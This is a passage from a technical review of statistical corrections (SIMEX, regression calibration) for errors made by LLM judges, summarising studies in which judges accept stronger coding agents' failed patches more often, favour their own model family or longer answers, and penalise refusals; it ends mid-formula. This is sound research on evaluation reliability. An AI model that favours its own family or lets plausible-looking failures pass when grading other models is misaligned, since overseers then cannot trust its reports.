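SIMEX barely changes the false effect of the second feature. That coefficient is zero without noise, rises to a peak at ζ = 0.2 and then slowly declines. The analyst sees only the nearly flat part around and beyond the peak, and has no sign from it that the coefficient drops steeply to zero as the noise is removed. The matrix version of regression calibration that Sondhi uses would recover both true values from the same information.

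*A double SIMEX approach for bivariate random-effects meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies* describes a version of SIMEX for regressions in which the outcome is also noisy. This version adds noise to both the predictor and the outcome.

### SIMEX on 16,940 interview responses

Ivey and colleagues' study of interview quality appears to be the only published use of SIMEX on covariates graded by an LLM judge. Using 16,940 responses, they regressed each response's contribution to the study's findings, scored from 1 to 5, on ten features. GPT-5.4 graded seven of these features on a three-point scale. The regression also allowed for differences between participants and between research projects. For SIMEX, they added normal noise to the judged features according to their reliability, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and estimated standard errors from 500 bootstrap samples.

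| Feature | Naive coefficient | SIMEX coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the research question | 0.922 | 1.320 |
| Personal meaning to the participant | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Specificity | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Spontaneity | 0.093 | 0.002 |
| Relevance to the interviewer's question | 0.081 | 0.040 |
| Understandable out of context | 0.030 | −0.013 |
| Clarity | 0.002 | 0.011 |

The coefficient for relevance to the research question rose by 43%. Dividing the uncorrected coefficient by alpha would give a similar result, 1.34 with the alpha between the judge and the median human rating (0.690) and 1.29 with the alpha among the human raters (0.714).

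The match is partly a coincidence, because the analyst has to divide by an adjusted λ when the regression includes other covariates. The other nine features account for about 38% of the variance in the relevance scores. If alpha were the reliability and those nine features contained no error, the adjusted λ would be about 0.50, and the full correction would give 1.83. A quadratic curve would give 1.37, close to the reported 1.320, though Ivey and colleagues don't name the curve they fitted.

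But a coefficient of 1.83 is hard to believe. Moving from the lowest relevance rating to the highest would raise the predicted outcome by 3.7 points, on a scale whose ends are only four points apart. Either alpha is a poor guide to the size of the error or the errors aren't classical, and probably both. Each relevance score is the highest of three to five ratings, one for each of the project's research questions. Taking the highest favours ratings that came out too high by chance, so the score's errors don't average zero even if the individual ratings' errors do.

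The coefficient on spontaneity moved in the opposite direction, from 0.093 to 0.002. Dividing it by spontaneity's alpha of 0.797 would have raised it to 0.117. It probably dropped because spontaneous answers also tend to be relevant, so the naive coefficient included part of the effect of relevance, just as the naive coefficient on release date included part of the effect of capability. Two other features also lost statistical significance. Given how the quadratic behaved in the two-feature example, the coefficients that remained significant may still include part of the effects of other features.

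GPT-5.4 scored the outcome as well as the features. Ivey and colleagues examined the 40 cases where the judge and the human raters disagreed most. Ten were brief replies such as "mm-hmm", which the judge rated lower than people did on most dimensions. If the judge underrates the same replies on both relevance and contribution, its errors on the two scores are correlated, and SIMEX can't remove that correlation by adding independent noise to the features. Relabelling all the responses with Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a similar standardised coefficient for relevance (0.494 compared with 0.536), but Gemini also scored both the features and the outcome.

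## Evidence that judge errors depend on quality and on the model graded

The standard forms of regression calibration and SIMEX assume that the judge errs in the same way whatever it grades. Testing this assumption requires outputs from models of very different ability and a way to establish the quality of those outputs without the judge. Programming tasks meet both requirements, because weak and strong models can attempt them and running tests shows whether the code works.

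### Failed patches from 35 coding agents

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared LLM judges with test results on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects. The agents were 35 public configurations of mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model read and edit code. Each agent wrote a patch (a proposed code change) for every issue, and the project's own tests determined whether it worked. The weakest agent solved 20.0% of the issues and the strongest 77.6%.

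Three judges then read each issue and patch, without seeing the test result or the agent's name, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding after seven eighths of the patches, so Li reports its results separately.

For a judge that only accepts or rejects patches, the false acceptance rate is the share of failed patches it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of working patches it rejects. Youden's J is the share of working patches it accepts minus the share of failed patches it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts working and failed patches at the same rate.

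| Judge | Median false acceptance | Range across agents | Median false rejection | Correlation of capability with false acceptance | Correlation of capability with J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% | 0.83 | −0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% | 0.76 | −0.72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% | 0.87 | −0.74 |

The wide range in false acceptance comes partly from differences in issue difficulty. Strong agents fail mostly on hard issues, where the judges accepted failed patches from every agent more often. In a straight-line fit, false acceptance is 38–48 points higher on issues that no other agent solved than on issues that all the others solved.

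To remove this effect, Li compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches on the same issue, and the correlations in the table use these comparisons. The rank correlation between an agent's capability and its false-acceptance rate averaged 0.82 across judges. The false-acceptance rate was 21–26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Judges also accepted working patches from stronger agents more often, but that rate rose more slowly, so J fell as capability rose, with a mean correlation of −0.75.

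Li had predicted this pattern from earlier data before reading any of these verdicts. Li then shuffled the verdicts 200 times among agents that had the same result on the same issue. The average correlations dropped to almost exactly zero, and no shuffle came close to the observed values. If an analyst measured capability by the share of patches a judge accepts, her errors would therefore grow with capability.

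### Reusing error rates from an older version

Li also looked at 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which gives 60 comparisons across the three judges. The judged difference between two versions was off from the tested difference by 3.8 points on average. Most of these errors favoured the newer version, and the judges overstated its improvement by 2.8 points on average. In one case, a change to Claude Sonnet 4.5's settings barely changed its test results (−0.4 points), but GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol scored it as a gain of 8.0 and 9.6 points. A majority vote of the three judges had an average error of 4.3 points, no better than a single judge, because the judges mostly erred in the same direction.

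A natural remedy is to measure the judge's error rates on the old version and use them to correct the new version's score:

corrected success rate = (judged success rate − false acceptance) / J.

Dividing by J undoes the compression that a yes-or-no judge causes, much as dividing by λ undoes attenuation. But this correction increased the error in 59 of the 60 comparisons, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

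In an invented example, an old version solves 55% of issues and a new one 60%. The judge accepts 80% of working patches from both, but 40% of the old version's failed patches and 50% of the new version's. It therefore passes 62% of the old patches and 68% of the new ones, and the judged gain of 6 points is close to the true gain of 5. Correcting the new score with the old error rates gives (0.68 − 0.40)/0.40, or 70%, which is an apparent gain of 15 points. The uncorrected gain was nearly right only because two errors almost cancelled. The judge's mistakes shrank the true gain to 2 points, and its greater leniency toward the new version's failures added 4. The correction removes the shrinkage but magnifies the effect of the leniency to 10 points.

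Even with a judge whose errors don't depend on the agent, the correction can add error, because it also magnifies sampling noise. In Li's simulations of such judges, it multiplied the average error by about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. How much error it adds also depends on the judge. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 did grade, the correction raised its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

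### Web agents and customer-service agents

Li found a similar pattern in AgentRewardBench, which contains expert labels for 1,106 attempts at web tasks by four agents. All 15 of its automatic evaluators accepted failed attempts by the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often than other agents' failed attempts on the same tasks (by 5.0 points on average), and accepted those by the weakest, Llama 3.3, less often (by 6.7 points). Four agents are too few to establish a trend with capability (p = 0.17), and these data suggested the prediction for the coding agents in the first place.

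Task difficulty had the opposite effect on the web tasks. False acceptance was 12.4% on tasks that no other agent solved and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent solved. A failed attempt at an easy web task may look almost right, while a failed patch for an easy issue may be easy to spot, but Li's data can't establish either explanation. An analyst therefore can't assume that a judge makes the same errors on different kinds of task.

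The customer-service data come from τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each attempted 155 tasks four times, and four judges graded the conversations. Claude's success rate on the retail tasks, measured by the final state of the database, was 9.0 points higher than GPT-4o's. Three judges overstated this lead, putting it between 11.3 and 21.1 points. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

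The likely cause of this reversal is a rule in the written policy that forbids an agent to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and about seven times in a typical successful retail one, while more than half of GPT-4o's successful retail conversations contained no violation. The database check does not cover the rule, but the judges were prompted to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of successful Claude conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The judge may have been right by the standard in its prompt, but its scores are still wrong for an analyst who wants to measure whether agents complete the task, and the size of the error depends on each agent's habits.

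### The follow-up and its limits

After finishing the main study, Li repeated the coding experiment with eight configurations of OpenHands, a different program for running coding agents. The same three judges graded 1,981 patches for the same 250 issues. Capability had a rank correlation of 0.94 with false acceptance and −0.94 with J, and leaving out any one configuration changed these correlations little. The pattern therefore isn't limited to mini-SWE-agent, although the follow-up doesn't show whether it holds for other issues.

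Both experiments are observational. The configurations differ in their underlying models, release dates and computing budgets, so something that accompanies capability, such as a tidier coding style, could be responsible. Li tested one possible influence in a randomised experiment, by showing judges the agent's closing message along with the patch. False acceptance changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of the increases was significant. Persuasive closing messages therefore don't seem to increase false acceptance much, at least when the judge can also see the code.

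The tests are sometimes wrong too. If strong agents' failed patches often work, judges are right to accept them, and part of the measured rise in false acceptance comes from test errors. To check, Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of the disputed patches, with access to the project's official fix. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests on 23.4% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted. But it disagreed about as often for weak agents as for strong ones, and adjusting for the disagreements barely changed the correlation between capability and false acceptance. This suggests that test errors explain little of the rise, though GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges. Li has prepared 489 patches for human review, which had not begun when the paper appeared.

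### Judges that mark by their own answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern on multiple-choice questions, where each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. They used each judge's answers as the answer key and marked other models against it. The judges were the most accurate models from each company, and the main data set for this analysis contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions.

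Marking of this kind can go wrong only on questions that the judge gets wrong. If the other model gives the same wrong answer, it gains an undeserved mark, and if it gives the right answer, it loses a mark it earned. The error in its score is therefore

share of questions with the same wrong answer − share that only the model gets right.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a judge marks answers correct when they match its own, but 20 of its own answers are wrong. A weak model answers 50 questions correctly. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, the model gives the judge's answer 10 times and the correct answer 4 times, so its score is 50 + 10 − 4 = 56. A strong model answers 85 questions correctly. On the same 20 questions, it gives the judge's answer 5 times and the correct answer 12 times, so its score is 85 + 5 − 12 = 78. The true gap between the models is 35 points, but the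 measured gap is 22.

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for pairs of accurate models, even when those came from different companies. In some cases, a judge greatly overstated the accuracy of models from its own company. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring error rates separately for each judge-model pair.

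### Why judged differences stretch or shrink

A judge that inspects answers can also shrink the differences between models. Suppose one agent solves 40% of issues and another 70%, and a judge accepts 90% of working patches from both. The effect on the 30-point gap depends on how many failed patches the judge accepts.

| Failed patches accepted | Weaker agent's score | Stronger agent's score | Judged gap |
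|---|---|---|---|
| 40% from both agents | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| 30% from the weaker, 60% from the stronger | 54% | 81% | 27 points |
| 20% from the weaker, 70% from the stronger | 48% | 84% | 36 points |

Judge errors usually compress the measured capability gap between models. A false acceptance rate that rises with capability reduces this compression, and if it rises steeply enough, the measured gap becomes larger than the true one. On average, the rise was that steep in Li's comparisons of successive versions. In a regression of harm on capability, a stretched capability scale makes the slope too shallow, and a compressed one makes it too steep.

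Which pattern occurs probably depends largely on the task. A multiple-choice question has one right option, and a judge that grades against its own answer gives no credit for plausible reasoning towards another. A coding judge has no finished solution to compare with the patch, so it may accept a wrong patch that looks right, and stronger agents may be better at writing such patches.

The error also depends on how strong the judge is relative to the models it grades. Kim and colleagues found that the error changes sign at roughly the judge's own accuracy, so a judge in the middle of the range overstates the scores of weaker models and understates those of stronger ones, which shrinks the scale. A judge stronger than every model it grades would overstate all of their scores. If it added the same amount to each, only the intercept of the regression would change, but if it added most to the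 weakest models' scores, the scale would still shrink.

Li's results don't show strong agents losing marks in this way, since the judges accepted more of their working patches. Using a stronger judge didn't remove the dependence on capability either. GPT-6 Sol accepted the fewest failed patches in the main study, yet its false acceptance correlated most strongly with capability.

When a judge makes the same mistakes as the models it grades, it could inflate the scores of weak models more than those of strong models, or the reverse. Weak models gain because they make more mistakes that the judge can share. But accurate models tend to make the same mistakes as one another, so a strong judge may also overlook a strong model's errors. This second effect could grow if future models become more alike in their mistakes. To tell which effect is larger, an analyst needs the judge's error rates on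 the weakest and the strongest models, not just its overall accuracy.

### A comparison with the wrong sign

Judge errors can also reverse the order of two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The answer key showed which model was more accurate. The figures below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points.

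| Subject | True difference | According to Mistral Large | According to Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen, but both judges scored it well below Qwen, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. They accepted about 98% of Qwen's correct answers but only about 75% of Gemma's. One possible reason is that Gemma often reached the right option with reasoning that the judges found incomplete. In that case, the judges were grading the reasoning, while the answer key measured the result. Similarly, GPT-6 Sol graded compliance with a policy, while the database check measured the outcome.

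Fiedler then corrected both models' scores using error rates from Qwen's answers alone. The biology differences became −33.0 points with Mistral Large as the judge and −21.8 with Gemma 4. For Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so Qwen's error rates did not approximate Gemma's well.

The law results show that an accurate comparison doesn't imply accurate scores. Mistral Large put the two models' accuracy at about 72% and 70%, but the true figures were 33% and 31%. Its errors were similar enough for both models that they cancelled in the difference, but they might not cancel if a third model were added.

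### Preference for longer answers

Answer length can link a judge's errors to the model it grades, because models differ in how much they write. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote pairs of human-ranked answers so that length favored the worse one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its verdict on 11.2% of the pairs where it had originally picked the better answer, o4-mini on 30.5%, and Auto-J-13B, a small model trained specifically as a judge, on 73.8%.

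Claude and o4-mini were almost equally accurate on the original pairs (88.7% and 89.0%), so accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of sensitivity to length. Some of the changes were probably just inconsistency, since across all 12 kinds of bias in the benchmark, Claude switched from right to wrong 384 times but also from wrong to right 291 times. All of these judges are fairly old, so the rates are a poor guide to current judges.

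Judges also differ greatly on ordinary, unaltered answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, where researchers had chosen the better answer in each pair. Their analysis accounted for citations, the amount of unique content and differences between the systems that wrote the answers. Gemma and Qwen judges strongly preferred the longer answer. Skywork, a model trained to predict human preferences, showed little preference for longer answers, and length had no significant effect on the researchers' own choices. Adding an instruction about length to the prompt left at least 97% of each judge's decisions unchanged, so such an instruction is unlikely to correct a judge's preference for length.

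If stronger models write longer answers, a judge that favours length will exaggerate their lead.

### Preference for a judge's own family

An LLM judge may rate its own answers higher because they are better, so higher ratings alone don't show bias. Recent studies account for answer quality in different ways, and their estimates of the remaining bias differ.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers with the authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher, on average, than the other seven did, and the mean gap was 1.22 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was about half as large. Noise alone can't explain this, because it pulls every answer towards the middle of the ranking, which helps weak answers but hurts strong ones.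 The study had no independent medical reference, however, so a model may have ranked its own answer highly because it made the same factual error when judging as when writing.

The preference extends to other models in the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models, with no model grading its own output. They compared how different judges treated the same family's answers and found a bias of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points across the four families, with Qwen 2.5 and Yi 1.5 both at 7.6. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gave a bias of 16.0 points for Qwen and none for Yi, but this measure mostly reflected which family wrote better answers (correlation 0.95).

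Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. The judges predicted text from their own family more easily, and accounting for predictability reduced the effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues are right not to call predictability the cause.

Other studies find much less bias. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments of four earlier papers, looking at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two. They measured how strongly the judge favoured its own answer, then replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after the swap, so most of it came from the judge's difficulty with the question. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

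Some of the remaining preference was large. On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no excess preference for their own answers, but the excess was 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. An analyst who switches to a larger judge to reduce random error may therefore get more favouritism.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested judges on choices that carried no writing style. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200, and the models then scored these choices on a seven-point scale. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the choices and the severity of the judges. This average excludes two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion to two neighbouring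 scores. The result fits the idea that judges respond to familiar text, since here there was none. However, judges scored the same kind of selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it their own than when it credited another model, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the models' names is therefore a simple precaution, although Ansari and colleagues found that revealing them slightly weakened self-preference.

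Results for particular judges are just as mixed. In the web-agent data, Li found that a Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures, while a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. In Fiedler's biology comparison, Gemma 4 underrated the accuracy of its relative Gemma 3 by about 10 points, while Mistral Large underrated it by 7.

A single judge can also be biased when the average bias across judges is close to zero. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average was not significant, but individual judges varied around it with a standard deviation of roughly half a point. In HearsayBench, Gemini-3.5-Flash graded itself and 14 other models, so Gemini's own bias matters there rather than the average. Refitting the line without the Gemini models would show how much the result depends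 on that bias.

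## What dependent errors do to each correction

LLM judges make errors that vary with the quality of an output and with the model that wrote it, so the textbook model W = X + U often doesn't describe their scores. A slightly larger model does:

W = a₀ + a₁X + U.

The constant a₀ is overall leniency, which changes only the intercept of the harm regression. The slope a₁ is how many points the average judged score rises when true quality rises by one point. A judge that gives a 4 to answers worth 2 and an 8 to answers worth 8 has an a₁ of 4/6, or 0.67. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, use the same model for food diaries, whose errors depend on how much people actually eat.

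In a straight-line regression with one covariate, this model covers any judge. The analyst can define a₁ as the slope from regressing W on X, and the remainder U is then uncorrelated with X. But U can still be related to harm. Let c be the covariance between U and the part of recorded harm that true quality doesn't explain. The naive slope is

[a₁β Var(X) + c] / [a₁² Var(X) + Var(U)].

Classical error is the special case where a₁ is 1 and c is 0, which gives the familiar λβ.

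SIMEX extrapolates to the point where Var(U) is zero, and calibration from repeated runs divides by the share of Var(W) that isn't noise. Either way, Var(U) drops out of the denominator and everything else stays:

SIMEX or replicates: β/a₁ + c / [a₁² Var(X)].

Calibration on a validation sample divides the naive slope by the slope from regressing human grades on judged scores, which is a₁ Var(X) / Var(W). The result is

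validation sample: β + c / [a₁ Var(X)].

Human grades of quality therefore correct for a₁, but none of the three methods removes c. These formulas favor the corrections because they assume the analyst knows all of Var(U) and SIMEX uses the right extrapolation curve.

### A judge that compresses quality

Suppose true quality has variance 1 and harm rises by 0.5 per unit of quality, as in the running example, but the judge has an a₁ of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.1. The judged scores then have a variance of 0.6² + 0.1 = 0.46 and a covariance with harm of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

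| Method | Calculation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Naive regression | 0.3 / 0.46 | 0.65 |
| SIMEX or calibration from replicates | 0.3 / 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Calibration on a validation sample | 0.652 / 1.304 | 0.50 |

The naive slope is already too steep, because the judge compresses a real difference of one unit into 0.6 of a point. SIMEX corrects only for noise, so it makes the slope steeper still, to 0.80 with the quadratic curve. You can see the problem in the validation sample, where the calibration slope is 0.6/0.46, or 1.30. Under classical error, it can't exceed 1.

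Repeated runs can't reveal the compression. A judge with an a₁ of 0.6, grading responses whose quality has variance 1, produces the same pattern of scores as an uncompressed judge grading responses whose quality has variance 0.36. Keogh and White note that repeated measurements can't identify a₀, a₁ or the correlation between the errors on different runs. For the same reason, Nab and colleagues allow replicates only when the error is purely random, and require a validation sample or a second, unbiased measure when it is systematic.

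Noise lowers the naive slope, while compression raises it. When a₁ is 0.6, the two effects cancel exactly at an error variance of 0.24, and the naive slope equals the true slope of 0.5. Correcting for the noise leaves only the compression, so the slope is 0.83 again. The correction brings the slope closer to the truth only if the judge is very noisy, with an error variance above 1.44. If a₁ is 0.5 or less, the correction never helps.

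A stretched scale is less of a problem. With an a₁ of 1.2 and the same error variance of 0.1, SIMEX raises the slope from a naive 0.39 to 0.42, which is closer to the true slope but still too low.

The 0.83 is the rise in harm per point on the judge's own scale, after correcting for noise. An analyst who only wants a correlation doesn't need to know a₁, because correlations don't depend on units. In this example, if harm has variance 1, the observed correlation is 0.44 and the reliability of the scores is 0.36/0.46, or 0.78. Dividing 0.44 by √0.78 recovers the true correlation of 0.5.

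A steeper slope after correction is therefore poor evidence that the errors were classical. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) has two of Anthropic's models, Haiku and Sonnet, score occupations, and estimates the attenuation factor from their disagreement:

λ̂ = 1 − Var(Haiku score − Sonnet score) / [2 Var(Haiku score)].

The formula assumes that the two models' errors are independent. The paper predicts that the correction will increase the coefficient, and it presents its results as direct evidence of classical error. But if two judges both shrank differences in quality to 0.6 of their true size, with independent errors of variance 0.1, λ̂ would be 0.78 and the correction would raise the slope from 0.65 to 0.83, further from the true value.

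Yes-or-no verdicts, like yes-or-no harm labels, always compress. Yang, McFowland and colleagues (2020) prove in *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* that the error in a binary classification is negatively correlated with the truth. For such a judge, a₁ is Youden's J. Averaging the verdicts over many outputs removes nearly all the noise but leaves the compression. If a judge accepts 90% of working patches and 40% of failed ones from every agent, J is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and regressing harm on the judged success rate gives twice the true slope. SIMEX with normal noise would barely change this, because there is hardly any noise left to correct for.

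Because a₁ and Var(U) differ between judges, the naive slope also depends on which judge the analyst picks. The compressing judge gives 0.65 and the running example's judge gives 0.33, although both score the same responses and the true slope is 0.5. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes this point about language models that label data. Each model has its own pattern of errors, so the choice of model changes the estimate and makes the finding harder to replicate.

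### One judge for capability and harm

Now suppose the judge is uncompressed (a₁ = 1) with an error variance of 0.5, and capability has no effect on harm. The same judge scores both capability and harm, and the errors in the two scores have a covariance of 0.2. The naive slope is 0.2/1.5, or 0.13. SIMEX, calibration from replicates and calibration on human grades of quality all give 0.2/1, or 0.20.

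All three corrections divide the naive slope by 0.667, so they enlarge a false effect as much as a real one. With about 290 responses, the false effect has an 80% chance of being statistically significant if recorded harm has variance 1, and correcting the slope doesn't change that chance.

In epidemiology, dependent errors can arise when people report both their exposure and their illness on the same questionnaire. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives this example and lists dependent errors among the exceptions to the rule that non-differential error biases estimates toward zero. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* explains that one wrong entry in a medical record can cause several errors. If the date of diagnosis is wrong, the patient's baseline measurements come from the wrong time, and the time from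 diagnosis to any later event is wrong too. Similarly, a judge that misreads what a user asked for could misjudge both the quality of the answer and its harm.

When capability does affect harm, shared error can offset the attenuation. With a true slope of 0.5 and the same covariance of 0.2, the naive slope is 0.7/1.5, or 0.47, which is close to the true value. The corrections raise it to 0.70. The naive slope equals the true slope when the covariance c equals β Var(U), here 0.25.

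The covariance c may well be negative, since a judge that favors an answer overall may overrate its quality and underrate its harm. With c = −0.2, a true slope of 0.5 becomes 0.20 in the naive regression and 0.30 after correction, while a true slope of 0.15 becomes −0.03 and −0.05. The estimated slope has the wrong sign whenever c and β have opposite signs and c is larger in magnitude than β Var(X), and no correction for noise can restore the right sign.

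There is a limit to how much correlation shared error can create. If true capability and true harm are unrelated, the observed correlation can't exceed

√(error share of W × error share of the harm score),

where the error share is the fraction of a score's variance that comes from error. For scores that are each 20% error, the limit is 0.20. In HearsayBench, shared error could explain the whole correlation of 0.92 between Capability and safety only if error made up at least 85% of the variance in both averages, which is implausible. The correlation of 0.65 among the 11 stronger models is easier to explain this way, but error would still have to make up about 65% of both averages, or more of one and less of the other.

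That limit doesn't cover a harm score whose error changes with true quality. If the grader's error in harm rises by d for each unit of quality, the slope of recorded harm on true quality is β + d, which replaces β in every formula above. Even a perfect measure of capability would give β + d. A bias toward fluent text in HarmProfile's harm score would have this effect.

High accuracy offers little protection against this bias. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, warns that a language model with 95% accuracy can still bias a regression arbitrarily if its errors depend on the variables under study. With yes-or-no labels the bias is limited but can still be large. Suppose a weak and a strong model each do harm in 10 of 100 runs. The judge misses five of the weak model's harmful runs and wrongly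 flags five of the strong model's harmless ones. It is 95% accurate on both models, but the recorded harm rate is 5% for the weak model and 15% for the strong one.

Calibrating the harm score as well adds bias to the slope. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* warns that replacing a noisy outcome with its predicted value generally biases the slope. If the harm score has a reliability of 0.8, the predicted values vary less than true harm, which shrinks a slope of 0.5 to 0.4.

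SIMEX can handle shared error if the analyst knows c. She adds noise to both scores at once, with covariance ζc between the two additions. In the example with no true effect, the slope at noise level ζ is then

0.2(1 + ζ) / [1 + 0.5(1 + ζ)],

which is zero at ζ = −1. The joint simulation therefore has to reproduce the whole covariance, at least in a straight-line regression. The rational curve recovers the zero exactly, and the quadratic gives 0.04. A version of regression calibration that Shepherd and colleagues published in 2012 also handles correlated errors in a linear regression, by subtracting an estimate of the bias that the outcome's error causes. Both approaches need an estimate of c, and repeated runs can't supply the part of c that comes from repeated mistakes.

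### A judge that marks down refusals

The same algebra applies when a rule-based check measures harm perfectly, if the judge's quality scores react to the harmful part of a task. Refusals are a likely cause. Suppose 20% of responses refuse, and refusing is unrelated to how competent the model is. The judge takes one point off the quality score of a refusal, and a refusal does 1.25 units less harm. Refusing then lowers both numbers together, and the covariance between the judge's error and harm is

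c = 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 × 1.25 = 0.2.

The penalty contributes 0.16 to the error variance, and ordinary noise adds another 0.34, so Var(U) is 0.5. As in the previous example, the true slope is 0, the naive slope is 0.13 and the corrected slope is 0.20. The regression makes capable models look more harmful because the judge gives low capability scores to responses that refuse to do harm.

Here the analyst can often fix the problem without human grades, because a refusal is easy to detect. Adding a refusal indicator to the regression makes the error non-differential, and the slope returns to zero. But if more capable models refuse less often and therefore do more harm, the indicator also removes that part of capability's effect on harm.

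Whether the penalty is an error depends on what X is meant to measure. If X measures competence, taking a point off for a refusal is an error, because a refusal is weak evidence about competence. If it measures how useful the response was to the person who asked, the low score may be correct. A regression of harm on usefulness would then show more harm among more useful responses, partly because refusals are neither useful nor harmful.

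### False acceptance that rises with capability

Li's coding judges accepted failed patches from strong agents more often than from weak ones. Suppose a weaker agent solves 30% of issues and a stronger one 70%. The judge accepts 90% of working patches from both, 30% of the weaker agent's failed patches and 60% of the stronger one's. The judged success rates are

weaker: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.48

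stronger: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.81.

The judged gap is 0.33, and the true gap is 0.40. An analyst has human labels only for the weaker agent, which give her a false-acceptance rate of 0.3 and a J of 0.6. Applying these to both agents, she corrects the two rates to (0.48 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.30 and (0.81 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.85, so the gap becomes 0.55.

Dividing by J magnifies the effect of the judge's extra leniency toward the stronger agent, as in the earlier comparison of two versions. That leniency adds 0.09 to the judged gap and 0.15 to the corrected gap.

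Applying the stronger agent's error rates to both agents is worse. The judge's J for that agent is 0.3, so the corrected gap becomes 1.10 and the weaker agent's success rate becomes −40%. A single J would give the right gap only if it were 0.825, which is higher than the judge's J for either agent. The analyst needs separate error rates for each agent, which give success rates of 30% and 70%.

In the harm regression, the correction turns an overestimate of the slope into an underestimate. If the harm rate is 0.20 for the weaker agent and 0.40 for the stronger, and the true capability gap between them is 0.40, the true slope is 0.20/0.40, or 0.50. The judged capability gap gives a slope of 0.61, and the corrected gap gives 0.36. MC-SIMEX with the weaker agent's error rates also gives 0.36. Each added round of misclassification narrows the judged gap and steepens the slope, so extrapolating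 back to zero error flattens the slope too much.

The calibration equation has to account for which agent wrote each patch, even when the validation sample covers both agents. With equal numbers of patches from each agent, 70% of the accepted patches and 14% of the rejected ones work. But an accepted patch works 56% of the time if the weaker agent wrote it and 78% if the stronger one did, and a pooled equation assigns 70% to both. Replacing each verdict with the pooled average for accepted or rejected patches shrinks the gap between the agents to 0.18, and the slope rises to 1.09.

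The formula (judged rate − false acceptance)/J is a case of epidemiologists' matrix method. According to *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, Barron introduced the method in 1977 for non-differential misclassification, and Greenland and Kleinbaum later extended it to error rates that differ between groups. In a response-level regression of harm on a pass-or-fail verdict, those groups would be harmful and harmless outputs, so the analyst would need the judge's error rates for each group.

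### Errors related to an accurate covariate

Suppose the judge overrates long answers, and the analyst controls for length, which she can measure exactly. Let s be the covariance between length Z and the judge's error. Yang and colleagues show what SIMEX then does to the coefficient on Z, in the simple case where Z is unrelated to true quality and a₁ is 1. The naive coefficient is

γ − βs Var(X) / {Var(Z) [Var(X) + Var(U)] − s²},

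where γ is the true effect of Z. The SIMEX coefficient is

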